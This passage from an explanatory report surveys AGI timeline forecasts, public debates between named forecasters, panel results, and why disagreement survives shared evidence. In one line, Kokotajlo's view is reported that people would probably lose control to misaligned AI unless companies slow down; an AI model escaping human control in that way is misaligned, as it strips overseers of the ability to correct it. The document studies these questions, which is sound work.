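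Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario that ended with superintelligence in 2026. Each participant estimated the chance of AGI by 2027, assuming events had followed the scenario up to a given stage.

| Latest stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Mid-2024: it becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
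| Early 2025: a larger model plays some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025: a model keeps learning from its users and doubles researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all of one company's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% surprised another participant. Erdil explained that he took the last stage to mean AI was doing all the work of running an AI laboratory, which he thought only AGI could do. If AI was doing only the research, he might not update at all. The exercise therefore revealed a difference in definitions that could easily have been mistaken for a disagreement about AI.

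None of the participants announced a new median at the end of the dialogue, and new models seem to have changed their forecasts more than the dialogue did. In comments from early 2025, Erdil said he had gone from 40 years to 30, and Kokotajlo still said 2027. Cotra's timeline had become much shorter because AI was mastering programming tasks that take a few hours about twice as fast as she had expected. She would have matched Kokotajlo's dates if AI assistants that shop and book meetings had also arrived in 2024.

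### Erdil and Barnett on Moravec's paradox, spring 2025

Erdil next had an unmoderated debate on Epoch AI's podcast with Matthew Barnett, a colleague with some of the shortest timelines at the organisation. They began by comparing forecasts of when GDP would have grown faster than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15 years away.

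Erdil's case rested on Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer play checkers as well as an adult but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that evolution has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning for a tiny fraction of that. The abilities that feel effortless may therefore be the most sophisticated ones people have, and the hardest to build into machines.

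Erdil added a way to recognise abilities that evolution didn't select for, based on how much people differ in them. Computers needed about 100,000 times more computing power and software efficiency, taken together, to go from playing chess like a modest club player to playing like a world champion. Champions' brains aren't 100,000 times bigger than club players' and don't use 100,000 times the energy, so most people must play chess far below what a human brain could manage. This suggests that evolution never selected for chess ability. People differ much less in how fast they can sprint, presumably because natural selection has brought most of them fairly close to the limit.

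Erdil argued that if people hardly differ in an ability, evolution has probably refined it, and AI should take longer to match it. He presented this as a tendency with exceptions. He thought it applied to agency, the ability to carry out a plan, notice when it is going wrong and adjust. Almost everyone has this ability, so it impresses nobody and job interviews rarely test for it, yet most work depends on it.

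Models in early 2025 were strikingly bad at some games and puzzles. Claude took about 72 hours to get out of an early cave in a Pokémon game, though its training data was full of walkthroughs. When something unexpected happened, models often concluded that the game was broken. In another test, models had to find a password in one of several numbered files, where an empty file meant that every lower-numbered file was empty too. The password had to be in the last file, but models opened files at random, even though they had to pay to open them.

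Erdil saw no trend in agency that he could extrapolate, so he fell back on a broad guess based on how much computation evolution might have needed. From this he estimated a median of about 30 years until AI could do any remote job, and roughly a 15% chance of AI on a par with the human brain by 2030.

Barnett replied that AI kept mastering whole domains, first games in the late 2010s, then language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning by the middle of the decade. At that pace, he argued, AI would master the rest in 10 to 15 years if only three or four were left. Erdil answered that AI had mastered those three domains while training compute grew by nine orders of magnitude, or about three per domain. He expected only a little over three more by 2030, enough for one more domain, which might not be agency. Barnett called this a very good point but still thought the missing abilities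 might produce little value separately and a great deal once AI had all of them.

Barnett identified transfer learning as a large crux here too. He hadn't expected language models to converse so fluently, and their fluency is also a problem for Erdil's rule. The rule predicts that conversation should be hard for AI because nearly everyone can do it, but models were fluent long before they were good at competition mathematics, probably because the internet holds an enormous amount of human language. Erdil himself thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens of models making and carrying out plans would be enough to give existing models agency. If so, agency was hard mainly because nobody had that data, and its long evolutionary history mattered less.

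### Kokotajlo and Narayanan, June 2025

Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated on the Bankless podcast in *AI DEBATE* (2025). Narayanan opened by saying that the world of 2027 would look more or less like that of 2025, and Kokotajlo agreed. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI companies automate their research and reach superintelligence during 2027, but the economy doesn't change visibly until 2028. If 2027 looks ordinary, the audience will therefore learn very little from that about who was right.

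Kokotajlo expected a fully automated economy about a year after superintelligence, while Narayanan expected change over decades and rejected the idea of superintelligence. He argued that more computation makes a chess player stronger, but that most tasks are like writing, which is limited by what people know about the world and by how persuasive any text can be.

Kokotajlo answered that superintelligence, as he defined it, need only be slightly better than the best people at every important cognitive task. Narayanan asked why something slightly better would transform the economy. Kokotajlo replied that in many fields the best people finish work in a quarter of the time a typical professional needs, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the fastest person so far were already at the limit. This is close to Erdil's reasoning about chess, since both men infer from large differences between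 people that performance well above the best human level is possible. Neither argument gives much reason to expect the same for tasks that nearly everyone does equally well.

Neither man gave up his position, but in November 2025 members of both teams published a joint statement in *Asterisk* magazine. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that strong AGI might not arrive this decade, that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, and that alignment was unsolved. The statement narrowed the dispute to whether strong AGI was near. The debate continued, and in June Hard Fork (2026) released an episode in which Kokotajlo argued with Narayanan's co-author Kapoor about the same two visions.

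### Kokotajlo and Erdil, November 2026

By late 2026 Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he had planned a debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo, but they agreed on much more than he expected. They disagreed mainly about how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%.

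Early in the conversation, Erdil also gave a 10–20% chance over three years to a narrower event, an explosion driven by software alone. The first figure also includes explosions that draw on new chips or real-world data, so the software-only figure need not be higher, even though its period ends almost a year later.

Kokotajlo thought companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil didn't think the evidence justified much confidence that this feedback loop would continue for many orders of magnitude. Both thought the chance was high enough that society needed a realistic plan for it, and that antagonising China made no sense if superintelligence would require a global treaty. They disagreed about a pause, which Erdil considered premature, and about how well future AIs would treat people.

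Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. This is consistent with the 20% chance he gave to an explosion within two years, because he thinks progress is most likely while computing power is still growing fast. If an explosion would quickly bring full automation, his forecasts imply about a 20% chance of full automation in those two years and a further 30% in the eleven or twelve years after that.

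### From unfamiliar tasks to self-sustaining research

| When | Erdil | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 99% of remote jobs: median about 2063 | 99% of remote jobs: median 2027 |
| Early 2025 | All remote jobs: median about 2055 | AGI: median 2027 |
| November 2026 | Full automation: median 2040 | Intelligence explosion: over 50% before 2029 |

Kokotajlo's forecast dates hardly moved overall, though his median had slipped to 2030 by early 2026. Erdil's moved by more than twenty years, even allowing for some change in the milestone he was forecasting.

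In 2023 Erdil expected AI to lose track of long tasks, struggle to debug complex code and lack intuition about which research directions were promising. AI now finishes week-long programming tasks, so the first two claims are much harder to defend, but research judgement remains in dispute. Erdil also used to see weak transfer learning as a reason why AI wouldn't automate research. Kokotajlo now expects AI to automate research first, and that research to then remove weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data.

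The new crux had already come up in the 2025 conversation with Barnett. The Duke of Wellington reckoned that Napoleon's presence was worth 40,000 soldiers, but Erdil pointed out that ten Napoleons would not be worth 400,000. Erdil also doubted that a hundred times as many researchers in 2010 could have worked out that transformers would succeed, because they would have lacked the computers to test them.

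Moravec's paradox may apply to self-improving AI. A self-improving system has to set goals, pursue them, judge the results and set new goals for a long time without going off course. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"; 张, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suspects that this autonomy, which comes naturally to people, could be the hardest thing to reproduce.

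Erdil may also soon see AI pass something like his old test for fast transfer. He told Patel that he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, by next year. An AI could do that after long practice on each game, so it wouldn't prove fast transfer. But he had said that strong transfer would bring him close to Cotra, and his median is now 14 years away, about as far off as hers was in 2023.

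### What public debate does well and badly

Debates help people find out what the other side means, because they can ask immediately. It is less clear that the arguing itself helps. Kokotajlo has since rerun the 2023 scenario exercise several times, and participants told him that writing down their own median scenario was more valuable than discussing it. Later sessions mostly dropped the discussion.

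Nobody scores these debates, and the questions keep changing. In 2023, one participant warned that the scenario's stages were too vague to judge later whether they had happened. In 2025, Erdil estimated that AI able to do any remote job was about 30 years away, or about 2055, but on the Dwarkesh Podcast he gave 2045 for AI that could do "literally everything" remotely. The difference in wording explains little of the roughly ten-year gap.

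An audience encourages simpler and more dramatic versions of people's views. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years, and Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people would probably lose control to misaligned AI unless companies slowed down substantially. The same few people also keep appearing in these debates. In *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) announced an October panel hosted by the trading firm Jane Street, with Kokotajlo, Erdil, Greenblatt and Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla.

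Debates may have more effect on listeners. Over three months, Patel went from thinking superintelligence was most of a decade away to expecting it by 2030. He was debating the question during that time, both on his podcast and off it, but he was also watching AI's progress in mathematics, so even he may not know how much the debates contributed.

A clear answer to the 2026 question would still be weak evidence about who forecasts better. If an intelligence explosion happens before 2029, it will favour Kokotajlo's forecast over Erdil's by a factor of at least 2.5 (50% against 20%). If it doesn't, that will favour Erdil's by a factor of at least 1.6 (80% against 50%).

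## How forecasters responded to the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Many people wrote down forecasts for 2025 and 2026, and many of the results are now in. Forecasters in both camps have seen the same new models, revenue figures and mathematical proofs. If shared evidence brings forecasts together, the two camps' forecasts should have converged over these two years.

### What the LEAP panel expects

The LEAP panel began in June 2025 and is due to run through 2028. Every month it asks 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public for forecasts and the reasons behind them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The experts' forecasts seem to differ little by field. Of 408 comparisons between the expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant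 difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

Some LEAP questions have no official statistic to settle them, so FRI asks what the panel itself will conclude. This caused a mistake in the first report, which said experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030. They had actually predicted that 23% of panellists would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone certain that most of the panel would reject it could have given the same answer. FRI corrected the wording after readers pointed out the error.

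The AGI question also depends on the panel's later judgement. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the professional.

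The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert's chance of AGI as 80%, and the median year, if it happens, as 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, but their median year was 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI happens, an expert who held both median views would give AGI by 2050 only a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5). The experts' 75% point is 2065, so this expert's chance would reach 50% in about 2057.

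### Who was too slow and who was too fast

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by LEAP's panellists, AI researchers, company heads and himself. He found that almost everyone had expected slower progress, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. The table includes FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark.

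| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in the spring |
| Share of work done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
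| OpenAI and Anthropic's annual revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

Both of Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most panellists'. He says he made mistakes partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he also misread low scores. On a steady curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark can look stuck shortly before scores rise sharply.

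The largest error was about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was 2054, 29 years away, but it took 21 months. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) dates OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, to 8 September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

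Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Todd suggests correcting the forecasts of company heads in general, because what they expected in six months took between six and 18. His own forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 also looks too high, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $131 billion by the autumn. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

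Todd chose which questions to discuss, and many of the forecasts he scores are his own. Most of the questions also concern software, mathematics or revenue, which all advanced as the same models improved, so the misses are not independent. Epoch AI surveyed a different group about 2025, largely people early in their AI careers, and their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a best score of 88% when it was 81%. "Almost everyone underestimated AI" is therefore a fair description of the LEAP forecasts Todd picked, but a less fair one of forecasts for 2025 as a whole. FRI could test the claim better by scoring every LEAP question that has resolved.

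### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions since *AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman AI | Mode 2027, median somewhat later | Mode 2027, median somewhat later | The analysis behind *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 | Median early 2032 | A new model, with a lower estimate of AI's early help to research |
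| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | Median mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 | Median January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed-ups and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The milestone changes twice, but the first revision was clearly towards later dates, since an Automated Coder is only a step on the way to superhuman AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) write in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. By the end of that year, AI was speeding up research about as much as they had originally assumed it was at the start of the scenario.

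The April revision instead moved the forecasts earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) revised their previous estimate that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. New models persuaded Kokotajlo that it was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland every 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. The change reflected his judgement of how much ability an Automated Coder needs, so someone who accepted every measurement could still have kept the old date.

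By August the group wanted a method that didn't depend on time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the gain in coding speed from AI, defined as the speed-up minus one. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 at the time, a gain that doubles every five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so this simple extrapolation gives May 2028. His overall forecast was six months earlier than that.

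### How closely events followed *AI 2027*

The group also grades its scenario by comparing each quantity's rate of change with the predicted rate. In February 2026, the average was about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench was far behind. The group predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

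Lifland and Kokotajlo's result of about 65% comes from averaging across categories, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. One of the grades also depends on whether progress is compared with the group's 2025 model or with the curve it published, which it had drawn incorrectly. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. With later data, the overall estimate rose to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August.

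These percentages translate into dates. The scenario's takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33.

| Pace compared with the scenario | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Summer 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 90% | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |

Even the slowest row is far closer to *AI 2027* than to the LEAP panel's 2050. But the calculation assumes a constant pace. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for that moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

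### Keeping the runs that matched METR

METR then published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures running behind *AI 2027*.

The group's model produces many runs, each a possible future with different values for quantities such as the returns to research. To account for METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 and took new dates from those. Kokotajlo's forecast was the most aggressive of the three made in August, but fewer than 4% of his runs would have reached that speed-up. The matching runs had a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave later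 dates, because the remaining runs had slower growth.

This method treats METR's estimate as exact, although METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the speed-up were really that large, and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who had given such a speed-up a 4% chance should then move to 25% (0.032/0.128) rather than to 100%. A surprise this large could also mean that the model is wrong, in which case the matching runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They also checked the result with simpler extrapolations, though most of those rely on Anthropic's recent pace or its staff's reports too.

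### Cotra's correction

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she guessed higher in case growth had sped up. METR then tested Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. In March, seven weeks after her original forecast, Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

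She may have overcorrected. METR's November update put recent models at about 40 hours, which is near the top of her January range and well below 100 hours. The two forecasts are hard to score because METR had added new tasks by then.

Cotra also began to doubt that time horizons would stay meaningful. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. If AI managers could divide projects well enough, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any length. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since somebody still has to understand the whole project.

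### Reactions to METR's report

METR's report changed several well-known forecasters' views within two weeks. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She works at METR but had no part in the report and saw only the public version. Patel cited the report as one of his reasons for now expecting superintelligence by 2030.

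In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did before. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, because a twofold speed-up rules out only the tightest limits from scarce computing power, and he still finds it plausible that such limits begin to matter later.

Others hardly moved, for different reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the report contained little that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't already said, and that people now revising their forecasts should have done so months earlier. He put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

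Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain. One of Patel's readers, Jim, objected that he used AI every day in a real job and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel largely agreed about ordinary jobs. His new forecast relies on AI research becoming automated first, so Jim's experience is weak evidence against it. Erdil's scepticism is more relevant because he accepts that AI is speeding up research but doubts that the feedback will continue for long.

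Anthropic's redactions also give readers a fair reason to discount the report. The LEAP panel last forecast AGI dates in the spring, so nobody yet knows whether the report changed the typical expert's forecast.

### Whether the gap narrowed

The gap has narrowed among people who follow AI closely. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the Automated Coder milestone were about two years apart in January, April and August 2026, because each new piece of evidence moved them by similar amounts. After METR's report, both expected the harder SAR milestone in 2027. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts were 36 years apart in 2023. Patel reports that Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027, 13 years before Erdil's median for full automation, although the milestones differ.

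LEAP shows convergence between some groups but not others. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. A 7 on this scale is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and an 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
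| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, but the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI most in the 2022 tournament, moved furthest. Most individuals changed little, however. Of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer.

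The AGI forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the LEAP panel still differ by more than 20 years, and most of that difference is about what happens after AI masters long programming tasks. The median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and expects AGI 20 years after that. Superforecasters expect the programming milestone in 2028 and AGI in 2047. If the milestone came three years early and experts made their AGI date three years earlier too, they would still expect AGI in 2047.

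Forecasters were not very good at naming the evidence that would move them.

| Forecaster | Crux named in advance | What happened | Did the forecast change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | How fast METR's time horizon grows | It grew faster than they expected | Yes, by about a year and a half in April 2026 |
| Patel | Whether AI can learn on the job | Still unsolved | Yes, because of mathematics and AI research |
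| Cotra | Whether AI transfers skills to unfamiliar games | No clear test yet | Yes, because of programming |
| Erdil | Whether AI transfers skills to unfamiliar games | No clear test yet | Yes, by about 20 years since 2023 |

Of the five forecasters, only Kokotajlo and Lifland saw a clear answer to the question they had named, and they revised their timelines in the direction they had said they would. The other three revised theirs by years while their own questions remained unresolved. None of the five left their timelines unchanged after getting a clear answer, but people who publish their revisions are probably more willing than most to change their minds.

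## Why the disagreement survives shared evidence

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people who know each other's probabilities for an event can't disagree about it. Kokotajlo and Erdil know each other's forecasts, but after hours of discussion in November 2026, Kokotajlo still put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. At least one of Aumann's conditions must therefore fail for them.

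### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considers two people with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either learns anything. Each then receives private information and updates their probability for some event. If these updated probabilities, called posteriors, are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

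To prove this, let P be everything that is common knowledge between the two. Within P, the first person could have any of several pieces of information, but their posterior must be q₁ in every case, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. The probability of the event given P is an average of these posteriors, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning for the second person gives q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

In Aumann's example, two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and says 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

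*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman 2015) identifies further assumptions in the proof of Aumann's agreement theorem and shows that people can rationally disagree if any one of them is weakened. AGI forecasters do not meet several of the theorem's conditions.

| Condition | Does it hold for AGI forecasters? |
|---|---|
| They share a prior, and this is common knowledge | No, they start from very different views of how fast the world changes |
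| Their posteriors are common knowledge | Partly, since they publish forecasts but often for different milestones |
| It is common knowledge that both update correctly | No, each camp doubts the other's reasoning |
| It is common knowledge that both learn only true things | No, developers in METR's 2025 trial wrongly reported that AI had sped them up |
| It is common knowledge that people who know something know that they know it | Doubtful for anyone |

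A published forecast may differ from the forecaster's estimate after weighing all the evidence. In the comments on Ord's essay for Forethought, one commenter gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. They say this is close to their own view before considering other people's opinions, and that their median is somewhat later once they do.

### Different priors

Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two people start at 50% and 1% for AGI by 2030, then see a result that is five times likelier if AGI arrives by then than if it doesn't. The first person's odds rise from 1 to 5, or 83%, and the second's rise from 1/99 to 5/99, or 4.8%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 49 percentage points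 to 79.

The gap closes only after several more results of the same strength.

| Results seen | Started at 50% | Started at 1% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 49 points |
| 1 | 83% | 4.8% | 79 points |
| 2 | 96% | 20% | 76 points |
| 3 | 99% | 56% | 43 points |
| 4 | 99.8% | 86% | 14 points |

The results also have to be independent. Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 reflects the same improvement in language models, so a dozen new records may count as only two or three rows of this table.

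If two people differed only in their priors, the same news would multiply their odds by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland come close to this pattern, since their dates for an Automated Coder both moved but stayed about two years apart. The two camps in FRI's 2023 study don't fit it, because the concerned group's median odds of catastrophe fell by about a quarter while the sceptics' rose by about a fifth. Each group had 11 people, so this is only weak evidence that something besides priors divided them.

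Some theorists deny that rational people can differ in this way. Aumann describes the economist John Harsanyi's view that people should assign different probabilities only if they have different information. Aumann notes that people who respect each other do disagree, which seems to count against Harsanyi's view. But Aumann doesn't consider this conclusive, because people can respect someone's intelligence and still suspect them of systematic bias.

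### Different likelihoods

Two people with the same prior can also disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is. Suppose both give AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and a model then passes a very hard programming test. One thinks such tests measure general ability, so a pass was 80% likely if AGI will arrive by 2030 and 20% likely if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 4, which moves this person to 50%. The other thinks companies can train models to pass any test, so a pass was 80% likely if AGI will arrive by 2030 and 70% likely if it won't, which moves this person only to 22%.

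The ARC-AGI tests show how hard it is to rule out the second reading. François Chollet designed them to measure reasoning about new problems and to resist memorisation. Sarma and colleagues report that by February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on the harder second version. They say it remains unclear whether this reflects better abstract reasoning or better methods for this kind of puzzle.

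The same finding can support both sides. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found in a 2023 paper that apparently sudden jumps in AI's abilities turn into smooth improvement when researchers score answers on a continuous scale. Sarma and colleagues point out that this undermines claims of sudden leaps but also fits steady progress from scaling up AI systems.

Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts for 2025 is good evidence that AGI forecasters differ in this way, since people with short and long timelines did about equally well. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AGI forecasting may resemble what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, in which researchers don't yet agree on what counts as evidence. If so, more data alone may not end the dispute.

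*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. The survey was about safety, but people with these two views could easily read the same test result differently. Many of the experts were unfamiliar with specific AI safety concepts, so some disagreement may come from arguments that only one side has heard.

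### Reference classes

Forecasters often choose a prior by looking at what usually happens in similar cases, called a reference class. AGI belongs to several, and they suggest different timelines. Major technologies usually take decades to change the economy, which suggests AGI will too. But AGI can also be seen as a test that people expected to be hard for AI, and such tests tend to be passed soon. When MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43%, and GPT-4 scored 86% three years later. AGI is also something people have wrongly predicted before. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions about AI's arrival, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

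The same history can support opposite conclusions. Fisher and Severini recall in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that in the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and expected progress to approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. A sceptic will see a warning against extrapolating exponential curves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that new technologies keep replacing old ones, so overall progress stays exponential. He expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

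Fisher and Severini conclude that the debate over whether AGI will transform society is mostly about the history and philosophy of technological change. That seems too strong for the debate over timelines. A reliable measurement of how well AI labour can replace computing power in research would change many forecasts, whatever the forecasters think about the history of technology.

FRI's participants differed in much the same way over what counts as normal. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both camps thought extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was extraordinary to claim that people would survive alongside something smarter, since many large animals died out after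 humans arrived.

The camps also broke the problem down differently. Sceptics listed the things that would all have to go wrong, while concerned participants listed the things that would all have to go right. Differences like this can produce very different timelines without anyone making an arithmetical mistake. If AGI by 2035 requires developers to overcome five independent obstacles, each with a 60% chance of success, its probability is 0.6⁵, or 8%. If there are instead five independent routes to AGI by 2035, each with a 40% chance of success, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

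These written reasons show that people use different reference classes, but not that their choice of reference class causes their forecasts. Someone who already expects AGI soon may find examples of fast progress more relevant.

### Cruxes that resolve late or ambiguously

Waiting is a slow way to settle the question. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already, and another gives it 4%. Counting from late 2026, their median arrival dates are 2031 and 2043. The first gives a year without AGI an 85% chance and the second gives it 96%, so each such year shifts the odds in the second's favour by a factor of only 1.13. It would take about 13 of these years to shift the odds by a factor of five.

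Intermediate evidence arrives sooner but is often ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues note that a rising share of AI research done by AI could mean progress is about to accelerate, or that companies need the extra help just to keep up the current pace. A lack of economy-wide gains could mean AI is spreading slowly, or that firms are still making the investments that come before large gains, as happened with electricity.

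Better definitions help only up to a point. A commenter on Ord's essay objected that people would argue for years about whether AI had become able to take over the world, one of Ord's thresholds. Ord replied that measurable milestones are also flawed, because a forecast of when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs depends heavily on the last few jobs. People might keep those jobs for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which matter little to the questions he cares about.

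FRI's results support this explanation for disagreements about risk, because even its best question for 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the median pair's gap. The results are less direct evidence about timelines.

### Private evidence

Aumann's coin also shows that how far you should move toward someone else's estimate depends on how much evidence they have, which you can't tell from the estimate alone. Suppose you have seen one head and three tails, so you put the chance of heads at 33%. A stranger who has tossed the same coin says 67%. You should move to 43% if the stranger tossed it once, 50% if they tossed it four times, and 63% if they tossed it 40 times.

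Readers of METR's report on Anthropic can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sarma and colleagues say that the best data on AI's role in research, such as internal productivity measures and records of code changes, belong to AI companies. An outsider who trusts METR's judgement should update a lot on the report, and one who doesn't should update less, even though both have read the same pages.

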